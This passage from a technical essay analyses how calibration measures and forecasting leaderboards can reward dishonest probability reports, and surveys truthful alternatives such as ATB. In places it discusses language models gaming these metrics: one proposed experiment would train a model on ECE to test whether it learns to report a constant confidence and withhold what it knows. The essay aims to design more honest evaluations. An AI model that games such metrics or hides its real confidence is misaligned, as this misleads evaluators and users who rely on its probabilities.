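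Qiao and Zhao show that this incentive remains after two changes that help with other measures. Scoring a random subset of the forecasts makes it harder to cancel past errors, but the margin keeps the exaggerating forecaster's error low on any large subset. Adding random variation to the true probabilities reduces the honest forecaster's error only to order T^(1/3), while the strategic forecaster's error remains exponentially small.

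They also found a second weakness: U-calibration is sensitive to tiny changes in the reports. Suppose every true probability is very close to 0.5, but each depends on earlier outcomes. After a true outcome the next probability is slightly higher, and after a false one slightly lower, with the steps halving each time. At the end, some threshold separates the events, so that every event with a probability below it happened and every event above it did not. For someone using exactly that threshold, the honest forecasts were wrong every time. Honest forecasts have an error of order T, while saying 0.5 throughout gives an error of only order √T.

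### Do larger tests solve the problem?

For binned ECE with a fixed number of bins, these problems are largely sampling noise, so evaluators can mostly fix them by using more questions. The table extends the 100-question example, keeping equal numbers of questions at each of the ten probabilities.

| Questions | Honest ECE | ECE when always saying 0.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.104 | 0.033 | 0.071 |
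| 2,500 | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.007 |

The honest error stays about three times as high, but both errors become small. On a test as large as Humanity's Last Exam, with 2,500 questions, the difference would be just over one percentage point, compared with listed errors of 20% to 89%. That difference could affect a comparison between two well-calibrated models but not one between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5.

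A larger test reduces this noise only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of questions. If each bin holds the same number of questions, the honest model's expected squared error is the constant model's multiplied by the number of bins. Ten questions per bin therefore leave about the same noise whether the test has 100 questions or 10,000. In the extreme case, unbinned ECE with all-different reports, each group has one question however large the test is. The honest error in Hartline and colleagues' example never falls below 1/3.

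For the smooth calibration error and the distance from calibration, an honest forecaster's total error over T forecasts is of order √T, so its average error shrinks as 1/√T. Hartline and colleagues note that the smooth calibration error is approximately truthful if the forecaster gives all its reports before seeing outcomes. If the forecaster sees outcomes as it goes, it can reach zero error by reporting strategically but not by reporting honestly, though the average advantage still shrinks as T grows.

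Larger samples help less reliably with U-calibration. They shrink the average gain from exaggerating doubt, but not the gain in Qiao and Zhao's sequence of probabilities near 0.5. With maximum swap regret, the gap can also remain of order T.

When evaluators break down the results of a large test, each group often contains few questions. Engineering makes up 4% of Humanity's Last Exam, or about 100 questions, so a ten-bin ECE for that subject alone could be as noisy as the one in the original example.

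Even with unlimited questions, an honest model and one that always states its average accuracy would both have a binned ECE of zero. A larger test therefore removes the advantage of always stating the average, but still doesn't reward a model for reporting its actual confidence on each question.

### Constant confidence in trained models

The models that learned to give up in the training experiments also stated the same confidence, zero, almost every time, but they did so by changing their answers, and their rewards were not calibration measures. ECE instead rewards a model for keeping its best answers and stating its average accuracy as its confidence in each one. An experimenter could test for this by fixing a model's answers, rewarding its stated confidence using ECE on small batches, and tracking how much that confidence varies between questions. If the variation disappears while the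 model's internal confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones, the model has learned to withhold information.

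## Calibration measures built to be truthful

Proper scoring rules such as the Brier score avoid the problems with ECE, but they are truthful without being complete, so a Brier score alone doesn't show whether users can take a model's probabilities at face value. A forecaster who says 15% for events that happen 5% of the time overstates their probability threefold. Yet its average score is 0.0575, far better than the 0.25 of a forecaster who correctly says 50% for fair coin flips, because the rare events are much easier to predict.

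Hartline and colleagues give a reason to doubt that any measure can be truthful, complete and sound at once. Suppose the outcomes alternate between false and true. A model that always reports 50% is calibrated, and so is one that reports 0% for every false outcome and 100% for every true one. Reports halfway between these, alternating between 25% and 75%, are closer to the outcomes than 50% is, but they are badly miscalibrated because the events given 25% never happen. A proper score improves steadily as reports move from 50% toward the outcomes, whereas a calibration error has to rise and then fall.

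### Scoring a random subset

Haghtalab and colleagues proposed the first fix, for forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast. It uses the smooth calibration error, which treats similar forecasts as nearly the same. The *subsampled smooth calibration error* (SSCE) is the average of this error over all possible subsets of the forecasts, with every subset weighted equally.

Scoring a random subset of the questions makes it hard for a forecaster to cancel past errors. In the earlier sequence of three-question blocks, the strategic forecaster balanced each coin flip with a question whose answer it knew. It says 0.5 for 200 of the 300 questions, and exactly half of those turn out true. But a random subset of the 200 is rarely balanced, and the imbalance averages about 2.8 questions. An honest forecaster says 0.5 only for the 100 coin flips, and its imbalance in a random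 subset also averages about 2.8, so the strategic forecaster no longer has an advantage in this example.

In general, misreporting can still lower a forecaster's expected SSCE. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that an honest forecaster's expected SSCE is at most c times the lowest that any strategy can reach, even when the outcomes depend on one another. The constant c is the same for every sequence and every length. If c were 2, misreporting could at most halve the expected error. The proof shows that sampling leaves every strategy with a minimum error that depends on how unpredictable the outcomes are, and that the error of honest forecasts is at most a constant multiple of this minimum.

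A forecaster who doesn't know the true probabilities can also do reasonably well on SSCE, keeping total error over T forecasts to order √T even against an opponent who chooses each outcome after seeing all the earlier forecasts. No forecaster can guarantee the same bound for ECE.

### Protecting people who act on the forecasts

A low SSCE doesn't guarantee that people can safely base decisions on the forecasts. A low U-calibration error does, but U-calibration rewards forecasters for exaggerating their doubt. Qiao and Zhao designed a measure to provide the guarantee without that incentive.

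Their *step calibration error* adds up the differences between outcomes y and reports r for all forecasts at or below a cutoff a, then uses the cutoff that gives the largest total:

step calibration error = max over a of | Σ (y − r) |, summing over forecasts with r ≤ a

The cutoff represents the threshold at which someone decides to act. In the earlier example of 1,000 events, half had a probability of 0.2 and half 0.8, and reporting 0.4 and 0.6 instead reduced the U-calibration error almost to zero. Under step calibration, the 500 forecasts of 0.4 add up to 200 expected events, but only about 100 happen, so the error is about 100. An honest forecaster's error would be around 10, all of it from chance.

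The step calibration error is also at least a constant fraction of the U-calibration error, so a low value limits how much anyone could lose by following the forecasts instead of the best constant report. Qiao and Zhao then average over random subsets, as in SSCE, to get the *subsampled step calibration error*, which is truthful up to a constant factor when outcomes are independent.

They also prove that no measure can achieve this for every sequence if it is complete and, like step calibration, never falls below a constant fraction of the U-calibration error. For any such measure, there is a sequence on which honest forecasts have an error of order T, while always forecasting 0.5 gives an error of no higher order than correct forecasts of fair coin flips, typically √T.

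The proof uses the earlier sequence of probabilities near 0.5, on which honest forecasts always mislead a decision-maker with a particular threshold. A measure that protects all decision-makers must therefore assign those forecasts a large error. But the outcomes are almost indistinguishable from fair coin flips, and a complete measure must assign a small error to a forecaster who says 0.5 for fair coin flips. Any measure that meets both requirements therefore gives a forecaster a lower error for saying 0.5 than for reporting the true probabilities.

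This sequence relies on extremely precise probabilities. If each true probability includes random variation of size c, the subsampled step calibration error is truthful up to a factor of order √log(1/c), plus a term that grows only as a power of log(T/c). The impossibility result therefore matters most when an opponent can choose the probabilities exactly.

### An exactly truthful measure

Most benchmarks collect all of a model's reports before revealing any outcomes. For this simpler setting, Hartline and colleagues designed the *averaged two-bin calibration error* (ATB), which is exactly truthful (Conference on Learning Theory, 2026).

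To calculate ATB, choose a boundary q between 0 and 1 and split the questions into those with reports below q and those with reports of q or more. Let L(q) be the sum of r − y over the lower group, and U(q) the sum over the upper group. Then

ATB = (1/T²) × average over q of [L(q)² + U(q)²]

with every boundary from 0 to 1 weighted equally.

Suppose a model reports 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 on three questions, and the outcomes are false, true and true. The differences r − y are 0.2, −0.4 and −0.1. The grouping changes only when q passes one of the reports, so there are four cases.

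| Boundary q | L(q) | U(q) | L(q)² + U(q)² | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.29 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 to 1 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

The weighted average is 0.158, and dividing by 3² gives an ATB of about 0.018.

The proof of truthfulness needs only the fact that variances of independent outcomes add up. Let p be the true probability for each question. Within either group, the sum of r − y has an average of Σ(r − p) and a variance of Σp(1 − p). The expected square of any quantity is its squared average plus its variance, so the expected square for the group is

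(Σ(r − p))² + Σp(1 − p)

Each question belongs to exactly one of the two groups, so the variance terms always add up to the same total, wherever the boundary lies. Averaging over boundaries gives

expected ATB = bias + (1/T²) Σp(1 − p)

where the bias is the ATB formula with the true probabilities p in place of the outcomes y. The bias is never negative, and it is zero when every report equals p. The second term doesn't depend on the reports at all, so no misreport can have a lower expected ATB than honesty.

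The same formula shows that ATB is complete. Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, an honest model's expected error is at most 1/(4T), which goes to zero as the test grows. Hartline and colleagues prove soundness by showing that ATB is at least 2/9 of the squared smooth calibration error, so it can't go to zero for a miscalibrated model. ATB also avoids ECE's sudden jumps, because changing the reports by an average of 0.01 changes ATB by at most 0.06.

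### Truthful and strictly truthful

Under a truthful measure, no misreport scores better than an honest report, but a misreport may score equally well. A strictly truthful measure also rules out ties. Whether ATB is strictly truthful or only truthful depends on what information the model has about the test.

The table gives the expected ATB for two 100-question tests. The first is the earlier example, which has a fixed mix of ten true probabilities. The second draws each question at random from a large pool with equal shares of the same ten probabilities.

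| Report | Fixed mix | Questions drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.001675 | 0.001675 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.001675 | 0.002500 |
| Always 0.55 | 0.004175 | 0.005000 |
| Rounded to 0 or 1 | 0.032925 | 0.033438 |

With the fixed mix, always reporting 0.5 scores the same as reporting honestly. Identical reports stay in one group wherever the boundary lies, and their errors cancel because the true probabilities average exactly 0.5. With random questions, the average true probability can differ between tests, and a constant report can't reflect that difference as honest reports do.

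Hartline and colleagues prove that honest reporting is the only optimal strategy when questions are drawn at random and the model's report depends only on the current question. Most language-model benchmarks fit this description. They present each question in a separate conversation, so the model can't adjust one report to suit the rest of the test.

The honest model's advantage over a calibrated but uninformative model is small, however. For any calibrated model, the expected ATB on random questions equals its expected Brier score divided by the number of questions. On 100 questions, the honest model's Brier score of 0.1675 becomes 0.001675, and the constant model's 0.25 becomes 0.0025. On 10,000 questions, the gap between them would be less than 0.00001. Any complete measure has this limitation, because every calibrated model's error must shrink toward zero as the number of questions grows.

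A larger test doesn't make the gap easier to detect, because the gap and the standard deviation of the constant model's ATB shrink at the same rate as the test grows. On 100 random questions, that standard deviation is about 0.0035, four times the gap. An evaluator can strengthen the incentive by splitting a large test into small batches and averaging their ATB scores. With one question per batch, ATB is the Brier score. Evaluators who want to know how informative a model's confidence is should still report the Brier score on the whole test.

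### Repairing binned calibration error

ATB belongs to a larger family of truthful measures. An evaluator can use any number of groups and form them from the reports in any way, as long as the grouping doesn't depend on the outcomes. The evaluator adds up the differences within each group, squares each total, adds the squares and divides by T². The same proof applies, because the variance terms still add up to Σp(1 − p).

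The usual squared ECE isn't in this family because it divides each group's squared total by the number of questions in the group, which lets a model reduce the effect of chance by moving its reports into fewer, larger groups. With ten equal-width bins and the fixed mix of 100 questions, an honest model has an expected squared ECE of 0.01675. Reporting 0.5 for every question puts them all in one bin and cuts this to 0.001675. Without the division, both strategies would have an expected score of 0.001675.

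Another repair is to sort the reports, break ties at random and cut the list into bins with equal numbers of questions. The model can no longer change the size of a bin, so dividing by it no longer creates an incentive to misreport. With ten bins of ten questions, the honest model still has an expected squared ECE of 0.01675, but the constant model's rises to 0.02425 because random tie-breaking scatters its questions across the bins, and the true probabilities in a bin rarely average exactly 0.5.

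Some measures in the family are not useful. With a single bin, a model that overstates half its probabilities and understates the rest could score almost zero. With a separate bin for each question, the measure equals the Brier score divided by the number of questions, T, so it approaches zero as T grows, even for wrong forecasts. For equal-sized bins, Hartline and colleagues suggest using about the cube root of T, or roughly 14 bins for the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam.

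Taking the square root of the final score, as the RMS calibration error does, can also make a truthful measure reward misreporting. The proof of truthfulness covers the average of the squared score, and averaging square roots favors scores that vary more. With the fixed mix of questions, the honest and constant models have the same expected ATB, but the constant model's ATB varies more from test to test. Its expected square root is therefore lower, so it would rank ahead of the honest model.

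### Forecasts made one at a time

Hartline and colleagues left open whether an exactly truthful measure could exist for forecasters who see outcomes as they go. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no complete and sound measure is exactly truthful in that setting, even if all the outcomes are independent.

The simplest example has ten questions decided by fair coin flips, followed by ten that are certain to turn out true. There is a 1 in 1,024 chance that the first ten all turn out false. An honest forecaster then has ten reports of 0.5 for events that never happened, which looks badly miscalibrated. If the forecaster keeps reporting 0.5 for the ten certain questions, it ends up with twenty reports of 0.5, and exactly half of those events happened. A forecaster that does this only in that rare case, and is otherwise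 honest, has a lower expected error than one that is always honest, under any measure that gives the balanced record a lower error. The full proof also covers measures that take the order of the forecasts into account.

The incentive can be tiny, since the gain guaranteed by the proof shrinks exponentially with the number of forecasts. Gokul and colleagues also construct measures that are very nearly truthful. One version takes the average smooth calibration error, subtracts an allowance for sampling noise, counts any negative result as zero, and adds a small multiple of the Brier score. For long sequences, the honest forecaster's expected error is at most a tiny fraction above the lowest possible, which is a much stronger guarantee than SSCE's constant factor.

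This version is less sensitive to small errors, though. The allowance can be T^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for 10,000 forecasts. Below that level, only the Brier term distinguishes forecasters, and its weight is also just 0.1.

### More than two possible answers

So far each question has had two possible outcomes. For a question with many options, a model can state a probability for each one, and evaluators usually convert these into yes/no forecasts. *Making and Evaluating Calibrated Forecasts* (Lu, Hartline and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of doing this. The *class-wise* method calculates a calibration error for each option and averages them. The *confidence* method uses only the option with the highest probability.

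The class-wise method preserves truthfulness, because honest reporting gives the lowest average expected error across options if it gives the lowest expected error for each one. The confidence method doesn't preserve truthfulness, because a model's reports also determine which option the evaluator checks.

An example with 100 options, based on one by Lu and colleagues, shows how large the difference can be. In every case, one option has a 90% chance of being right and another has a 10% chance. An uninformative model gives each option a probability of 1%, which is calibrated if all options are right equally often overall. The table shows the expected error on n cases, using equal-sized bins and unnormalized squared totals.

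| Reports | Confidence method | Class-wise method |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.0900/n | 0.0018/n |
| 1% for every option | 0.0099/n | 0.0099/n |

Under the confidence method, the uninformative model has about one ninth of the honest model's error. Its error is lower because the option checked is almost certainly wrong, which makes the outcome easy to predict. Under the class-wise method, the honest model has less than a fifth of the uninformative model's error.

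Lu and colleagues tested these measures on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. They fine-tuned six image-recognition models, saved versions throughout training, and compared those versions on 10,000 test images using either 20 or 2,000 bins. Under ordinary ECE and the confidence method, more accurate versions had lower calibration errors with 2,000 bins but higher ones with 20. The truthful class-wise measure ranked the versions much more consistently, and those with better log scores generally ranked higher.

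That agreement is partly guaranteed, because for calibrated models the truthful class-wise measure is the Brier score multiplied by a constant, so both rank the models the same way. The experiment shows that the ranking remains reasonably reliable for real, imperfectly calibrated models. It doesn't show how a model would behave if it were trained on the measure.

Language-model benchmarks usually ask for one answer and a confidence in it, which creates the same problem as the confidence method. As with training on the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect ATB by giving nonsense answers with zero confidence. ATB is therefore suitable only if the answers are already fixed. For multiple-choice questions, an evaluator could instead ask for a probability for every option and use the class-wise method.

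### Related questions and uncertain answer keys

The proof for ATB assumes that the outcomes are independent. Suppose a test includes two differently worded versions of a question about whether a certain bridge opened before 1900, and the model's actual probability for "yes" is 0.5. The outcomes will be both true or both false. Reporting 0.5 twice gives an expected ATB of 0.25, but reporting 0.21 and 0.79 lowers it to about 0.20, because many boundaries then put the questions in different groups and their errors are no longer added together before squaring. The Brier score scores each question separately, so it would still reward reporting 0.5 both times.

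This problem can arise even when questions don't overlap. A model that suspects it is overconfident about chemistry in general should expect its chemistry answers to do better or worse together, so the outcomes are not independent given what it believes.

ATB also needs a correct answer key. If the key marks 5% of correct answers wrong and 5% of wrong answers correct, a model that is 90% sure of an answer does best by reporting 86%, the chance that the key will mark the answer correct. Proper scoring rules have the same limitation. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that even defining the prediction and its confidence can be hard for open-ended text, though existing calibration metrics work once a grader can mark each reply right or wrong.

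### Use on language models

Evaluations of language models still rely mainly on older measures. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which covers GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models, uses the Brier score, the average difference between confidence and accuracy, ten-bin ECE and smoothed ECE. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) uses ten-bin ECE, smoothed ECE, the Brier score and AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It measures how well confidence ranks the answers but does not measure whether the confidence values match actual accuracy.

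Adding ATB to these evaluations would take little extra work. It uses the confidences and marks they already collect, and the calculation only requires sorting the confidences and going through the list, with no further model calls. An experimenter could test whether training on ATB keeps a language model's confidence informative by adding a second model, trained on ATB with randomly chosen questions, to the ECE experiment proposed earlier. If the theory carries over to training, the second model should keep giving different confidences to easy and hard questions even if the first drifts toward a constant.

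## Leaderboard ranks and combined scores

Evaluators usually average scores over many questions, rescale them, combine them with other scores and rank models by the result. A proper score for each question rewards honest reports only if the forecaster's goal is the best expected score. If the goal is to rank first, or to raise some other function of the scores, the forecaster may do better by misreporting.

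### A prize for first place

Suppose two forecasters both believe that an event has a probability of 0.6, and the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. If both report 0.6, they tie and each wins half the time. If one reports 0.61 instead, that report is closer to the outcome whenever the event happens, so the forecaster who made it wins with probability 0.6. The misreport raises that forecaster's expected Brier penalty by only 0.0001.

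The rival can reply with a slightly higher report, and this continues until both report 1. Each then wins half the time, as before, but their expected penalty has risen from 0.24 to 0.40, and the organizer can no longer tell that they believed 0.6. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) found in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* that forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival should typically exaggerate toward 0 or 1.

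A forecaster with less information can gain even more by misreporting. If one forecaster correctly reports 0.3 and a rival who knows nothing reports 0.5, the rival wins only when the event happens, which is 30% of the time. If the rival instead tosses a coin to choose between reporting 0 and 1, it wins half the time, although its expected Brier penalty doubles from 0.25 to 0.50. If the informed forecaster responds by reporting 0, the coin-tossing rival still wins 40% of the time.

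### Contests with many questions

A long contest doesn't remove this problem, though many people assume it does. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that a clear leader can still gain by hedging, or understating its confidence.

Suppose two models are ranked by Brier score on 20 independent questions, each with one answer that has a 70% chance of being right. The strong model can identify that answer, and the weak model always reports 0.5. If the strong model honestly reports 0.7, it beats the weak one when more than 12 of the likely answers turn out right. If it reports 0.6, it needs more than 11. Reporting 0.6 instead of 0.7 raises its chance of winning from 83% to 92%, counting ties as half a win, even though its expected Brier penalty per question rises from 0.21 to 0.22.

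On 100 questions, the same hedge raises the chance of winning from 98.3% to 99.9%. The gain shrinks as the contest gets longer, but the best report does not move toward 0.7. Monroe and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For instance, if the leader's probabilities are all 0.9 or 0.1 and there are at least 32 questions, moving every report 0.2 closer to one half beats staying near the honest reports. They also show that reports stay roughly honest when there are two contestants who both have a real chance of winning and are unsure enough about each other's reports and the outcomes.

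Trailing entrants need more variable scores, which they can get by betting on an event that affects many questions at once. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of questions about US politics in 2025, asked before the 2024 presidential election. Suppose the election is a coin flip, and each of 100 questions has a 90% chance of "yes" if one candidate wins and 10% if the other does. An honest forecaster reports 0.5 on every question and has a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who assumes the first candidate will win reports 0.9 on every question. Its expected score is worse, at 0.41, but half the time it scores about 0.09 and beats every honest entrant.

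Human contestants do this. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest who chose answers to maximize the chance of winning, and the winner of a 2017 basketball forecasting contest on the data science platform Kaggle said he had modeled his competitors' likely submissions and optimized his own against them. It is unclear whether AI forecasters do the same. Paleka and colleagues note that current models are not very consistent, which would make it hard for them to carry one assumption through many answers. But an overconfident model whose assumptions happened to be right could still top a leaderboard without having planned to.

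### Choosing the winner by lottery

In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) prove that no deterministic contest always makes honesty strictly better than every misreport. A deterministic contest has finitely many possible results, but a forecaster can choose from infinitely many reports, so some reports must tie.

Their repair is a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. With n forecasters and a score of 1 minus the Brier penalty, each forecaster's chance of winning on a single question is

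1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

A forecaster's chance of winning rises in proportion to their own proper score, and their report can't change the other terms, so only an honest report maximizes that chance. In the opening example, reporting 0.61 instead of 0.6 lowers it from 50% to 49.995%.

However, the lottery often selects the wrong winner. With n forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster in a field of 100 wins at most 2% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues propose a second version that holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, and forecasters believe they are, this version still rewards honesty and, with enough questions, almost always selects the best forecaster.

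The lottery may need a great many questions, though. The strong model in the 20-question example would win each lottery with probability 0.52, so it would need about 1,700 questions to have a 95% chance of winning overall, compared with about 57 in an ordinary contest between honest entrants. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that, with n entrants, the lottery needs on the order of n log n questions, while an ordinary contest between honest entrants needs on the order of log n. Another repair, which adds noise when choosing the winner, also needs only on the order of log n questions, but it makes reports only approximately honest. Srinivasan and colleagues know of no meaningful competition that has used either repair.

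Srinivasan and colleagues propose a method that avoids randomness. For each entrant, it combines the other entrants' forecasts into the estimate that best fits the outcomes, then scores the entrant against that estimate. If an event with a true probability of 5% happens, a forecaster who said 6% might be compared with an estimate of 4% instead of with the outcome, 1, so luck matters less. On real forecasting data, the method's scores predicted entrants' later performance better than ordinary scores did. They prove that honesty can be an equilibrium when the organizer scores against the true probabilities, but they do not prove this for scoring against the method's estimates.

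### Ratios and square roots

Even without a prize, combining scores can change the best report, as with the skill scores mentioned earlier. Suppose the forecaster believes 0.6, the reference forecast is 0.8, and the evaluator divides the forecaster's penalty by the reference's on each question. The reference's penalty is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so the forecaster's penalty counts 16 times as much when the event happens, and its best report is 0.96 instead of 0.6.

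Averaging over a long test before dividing reduces the distortion. Subtracting the reference's penalty rather than dividing by it removes the distortion, because the forecaster's report can't affect the amount subtracted. Witkowski and colleagues use subtraction in their lottery for this reason.

Square roots cause a similar problem. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with expert human forecasters on real events, reports a *Brier Index*:

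(1 − √Brier score) × 100

Always reporting 0.5 gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first described the index as strictly proper in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, then corrected this in March 2026 after readers objected. On a single question, the index depends only on the absolute error, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 maximizes their expected index by reporting 1. If they believe 0.7 on each of three independent questions and give the same report for all three, the best report is about 0.87. With ten such questions it is very close to 0.7, and ForecastBench scores each model on hundreds of questions.

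Taking the square root after averaging also leaves the ranking unchanged, but taking it for each category and then averaging can change it. A model with Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.16 in two categories has a worse average than one with 0.09 in both, but the two would tie on the average index.

### Averages across tests

Averaging proper scores with fixed weights keeps honesty optimal, because each report affects only its own score. But the weights determine which skills count. Paleka and colleagues compare two forecasters on 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. One predicts the rare events perfectly but has no skill on the coin flips, so its overall Brier score is 0.125. The other has no skill on the rare events but scores 0.15 on the coin flips, where a forecaster with no skill would score 0.25. It wins with an overall score of about 0.10.

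Composite indices often rescale each test's scores before averaging them. If the evaluator fixes the top and bottom of each scale in advance, honest reporting remains optimal wherever the original scores rewarded it. Problems arise when the entrants' own scores set the scale, for example when the best score on each test becomes 1 and the worst becomes 0.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Index without D | Index with D |
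|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0.33 |
| D | 60 | 0 | – | 0 |

Models A and B tie until someone enters model D, which scores zero on the second test. That zero stretches the scale for that test and shrinks B's advantage there, so A's developer would gain by submitting a deliberately bad model.

A composite score also has the flaws of its parts, so one that includes plain accuracy still rewards guessing. Combining two simple metrics can add problems that are not visible in either one alone, as in the overall index from Artificial Analysis discussed earlier.

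### Skipped questions and multiple entries

If an evaluator averages scores over only the questions a model answers, the model can improve its average by skipping hard ones. Suppose a model is 90% sure of 50 answers and 60% sure of another 50. Its expected Brier score is 0.165 if it gives a probability for all of them and 0.09 if it skips the less certain half.

Filling each gap with a forecast of 0.5 fixes this. The filled-in forecast always has a penalty of 0.25, while an honest forecast of p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25. Filling gaps with a good outside forecast, such as a market price, would reward models for skipping any question on which they expected to do worse than that forecast.

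Allowing multiple entries gives developers an incentive to report selectively, even if every forecast is honest. If five equally good versions of a model have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of the five will score about 1.2 points above their true level on average. A developer who publishes only that version gains those points without improving the model.

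The gain can be much larger with dishonest forecasts. In the election example, a developer could submit one system that assumes the first candidate will win and another that assumes the second will. One is certain to score about 0.09 and beat every honest entrant, though each has an expected score of 0.41. Evaluators can prevent this by having each developer name one main entry in advance or by averaging all of a developer's entries. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods with different starting dates, so that one lucky assumption can't determine every result.

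### ForecastBench

ForecastBench's rules avoid most of these problems. Half of the 500 questions in each round come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and a program generates the other half from databases on topics such as armed conflict and stock prices. Forecasters answer different sets of questions, so the benchmark adjusts each Brier score for difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code and data, explains that for market questions the benchmark subtracts the market price's Brier score. This subtraction does not change which forecast is best to report.

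For database questions, the benchmark estimates difficulty from forecasters' scores, including the entrant's own. In the simplest case, where all n forecasters answer every question and a question's difficulty is their average score, including the entrant's score only multiplies its effect by 1 − 1/n, so honest reporting remains optimal.

Entrants must answer at least 95% of the questions, and according to Dominus, the benchmark fills missing forecasts with 0.5. The overall score is a small composite index, the plain average of the market and database results. Its equal weights do not reward misreporting, but they make some questions matter much more than others. The human experts, called superforecasters, had 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved database questions by August 2026, so each market question counted about nine times as much as each database question.

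Ranking and market prices create the remaining incentives. In July 2026, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a p-value of 0.41 for the difference. When chance can easily change the order, an entrant who cares only about rank has a reason to take risks. The same post reports that three entries from one company, Torchcast, led the preliminary leaderboard. This shows that the rules allow a team several chances to rank first, though it isn't evidence of gaming.

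The benchmark also gives forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. If a model's belief is less accurate than the price, a developer can get a better score by having the system output the price. Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score on market questions by always submitting that price.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
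| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, given the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

About three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no better than copying market prices would have. Of 531 sets of forecasts, 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with the market. Dominus cautions that this shows the forecasts resemble market prices, but not how the systems made them. A model may be reporting its belief honestly if it has read the price and has no reason to disagree with it.

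### Prophet Arena

Prophet Arena is a live benchmark in which models receive news and market prices and respond with probabilities. Its three main metrics, described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), are the Brier score, ECE, and the average return from betting one dollar on each market according to the model's forecast.

The betting rule is to buy "yes" if the model's reported probability is at least the market price and "no" otherwise. The bet depends only on which side of the price the report falls, so if the price is 0.5, a model whose actual estimate is 0.6 earns the same return whether it reports 0.51, 0.6 or 1. An honest report maximizes the expected return, but so do many misreports. The market baseline reports the price itself, so its bet would always be "yes", and its return is little evidence of the value of its forecasts.

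Average return also gives long shots a large influence. Suppose the price is 0.02 and a model believes the probability is 0.01. If it reports honestly, $1 is bet on "no", with an expected return of $1.01. If it reports 0.03, the $1 is bet on "yes", which cuts the expected return to $0.50 but gives a 1% chance of $50. A trailing entrant who cares about rank might prefer that gamble.

Yang and colleagues highlight five models whose ranking depended on the metric. The evaluation covered 1,367 events that ended before October 11, 2025.

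| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | Average return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | 0.943 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | 0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | 0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | 0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | 0.805 |
| Market baseline | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.899 |

Grok 4 came second on the Brier score but fourth on returns, and every model lost money. The experiment did not train or select models on these metrics, so it gives no evidence about whether models would exploit the metrics' weaknesses. Of the three metrics, only the Brier score makes the honest probability the unique best report.

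### Forecasts that change the outcome

Proper scoring rules are designed for forecasts that don't affect the event, but a published forecast of a bank run might cause one. Suppose the probability of a run is 0.2 + 0.6r when the forecast is r. The only forecast that matches the resulting probability is 0.5, and its expected Brier penalty is 0.25. A forecast of 0 makes the probability 0.2, and a forecast of 1 makes it 0.8. Both have an expected penalty of 0.20, and every other forecast also has a lower expected penalty than the accurate one.

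Advice can have the same effect by changing a decision. Suppose a manager will fund whichever of two projects has the higher forecast chance of success. Project A has a 60% chance and project B has 5%. If the adviser reports honestly, the manager funds A and the adviser's expected penalty is 0.24. If the adviser reports 0% for A, the manager funds B instead, so nobody can check the false forecast against A's outcome, and the expected penalty falls to 0.0475.

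The manager could fix this by sometimes choosing at random. If the manager funds each project with a known, positive probability and divides the adviser's penalty by that probability, the adviser's expected total penalty is the same as if both projects had been funded, so honesty is optimal again. But the manager must then occasionally fund the worse project, and the adviser's score varies greatly.

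Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, discusses other solutions, including making advisers compete for a fixed total reward, and analyzes a further problem: a report may influence the evaluator who grades it. Let γ be the amount by which honesty beats the best misreport when the grade is independent of the report, and D the adviser's outside interest in the decision. Let L measure how much the payment can change with the grade, and ε how much the report can shift the probabilities of different grades. Honesty remains optimal if

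γ > D + 2Lε

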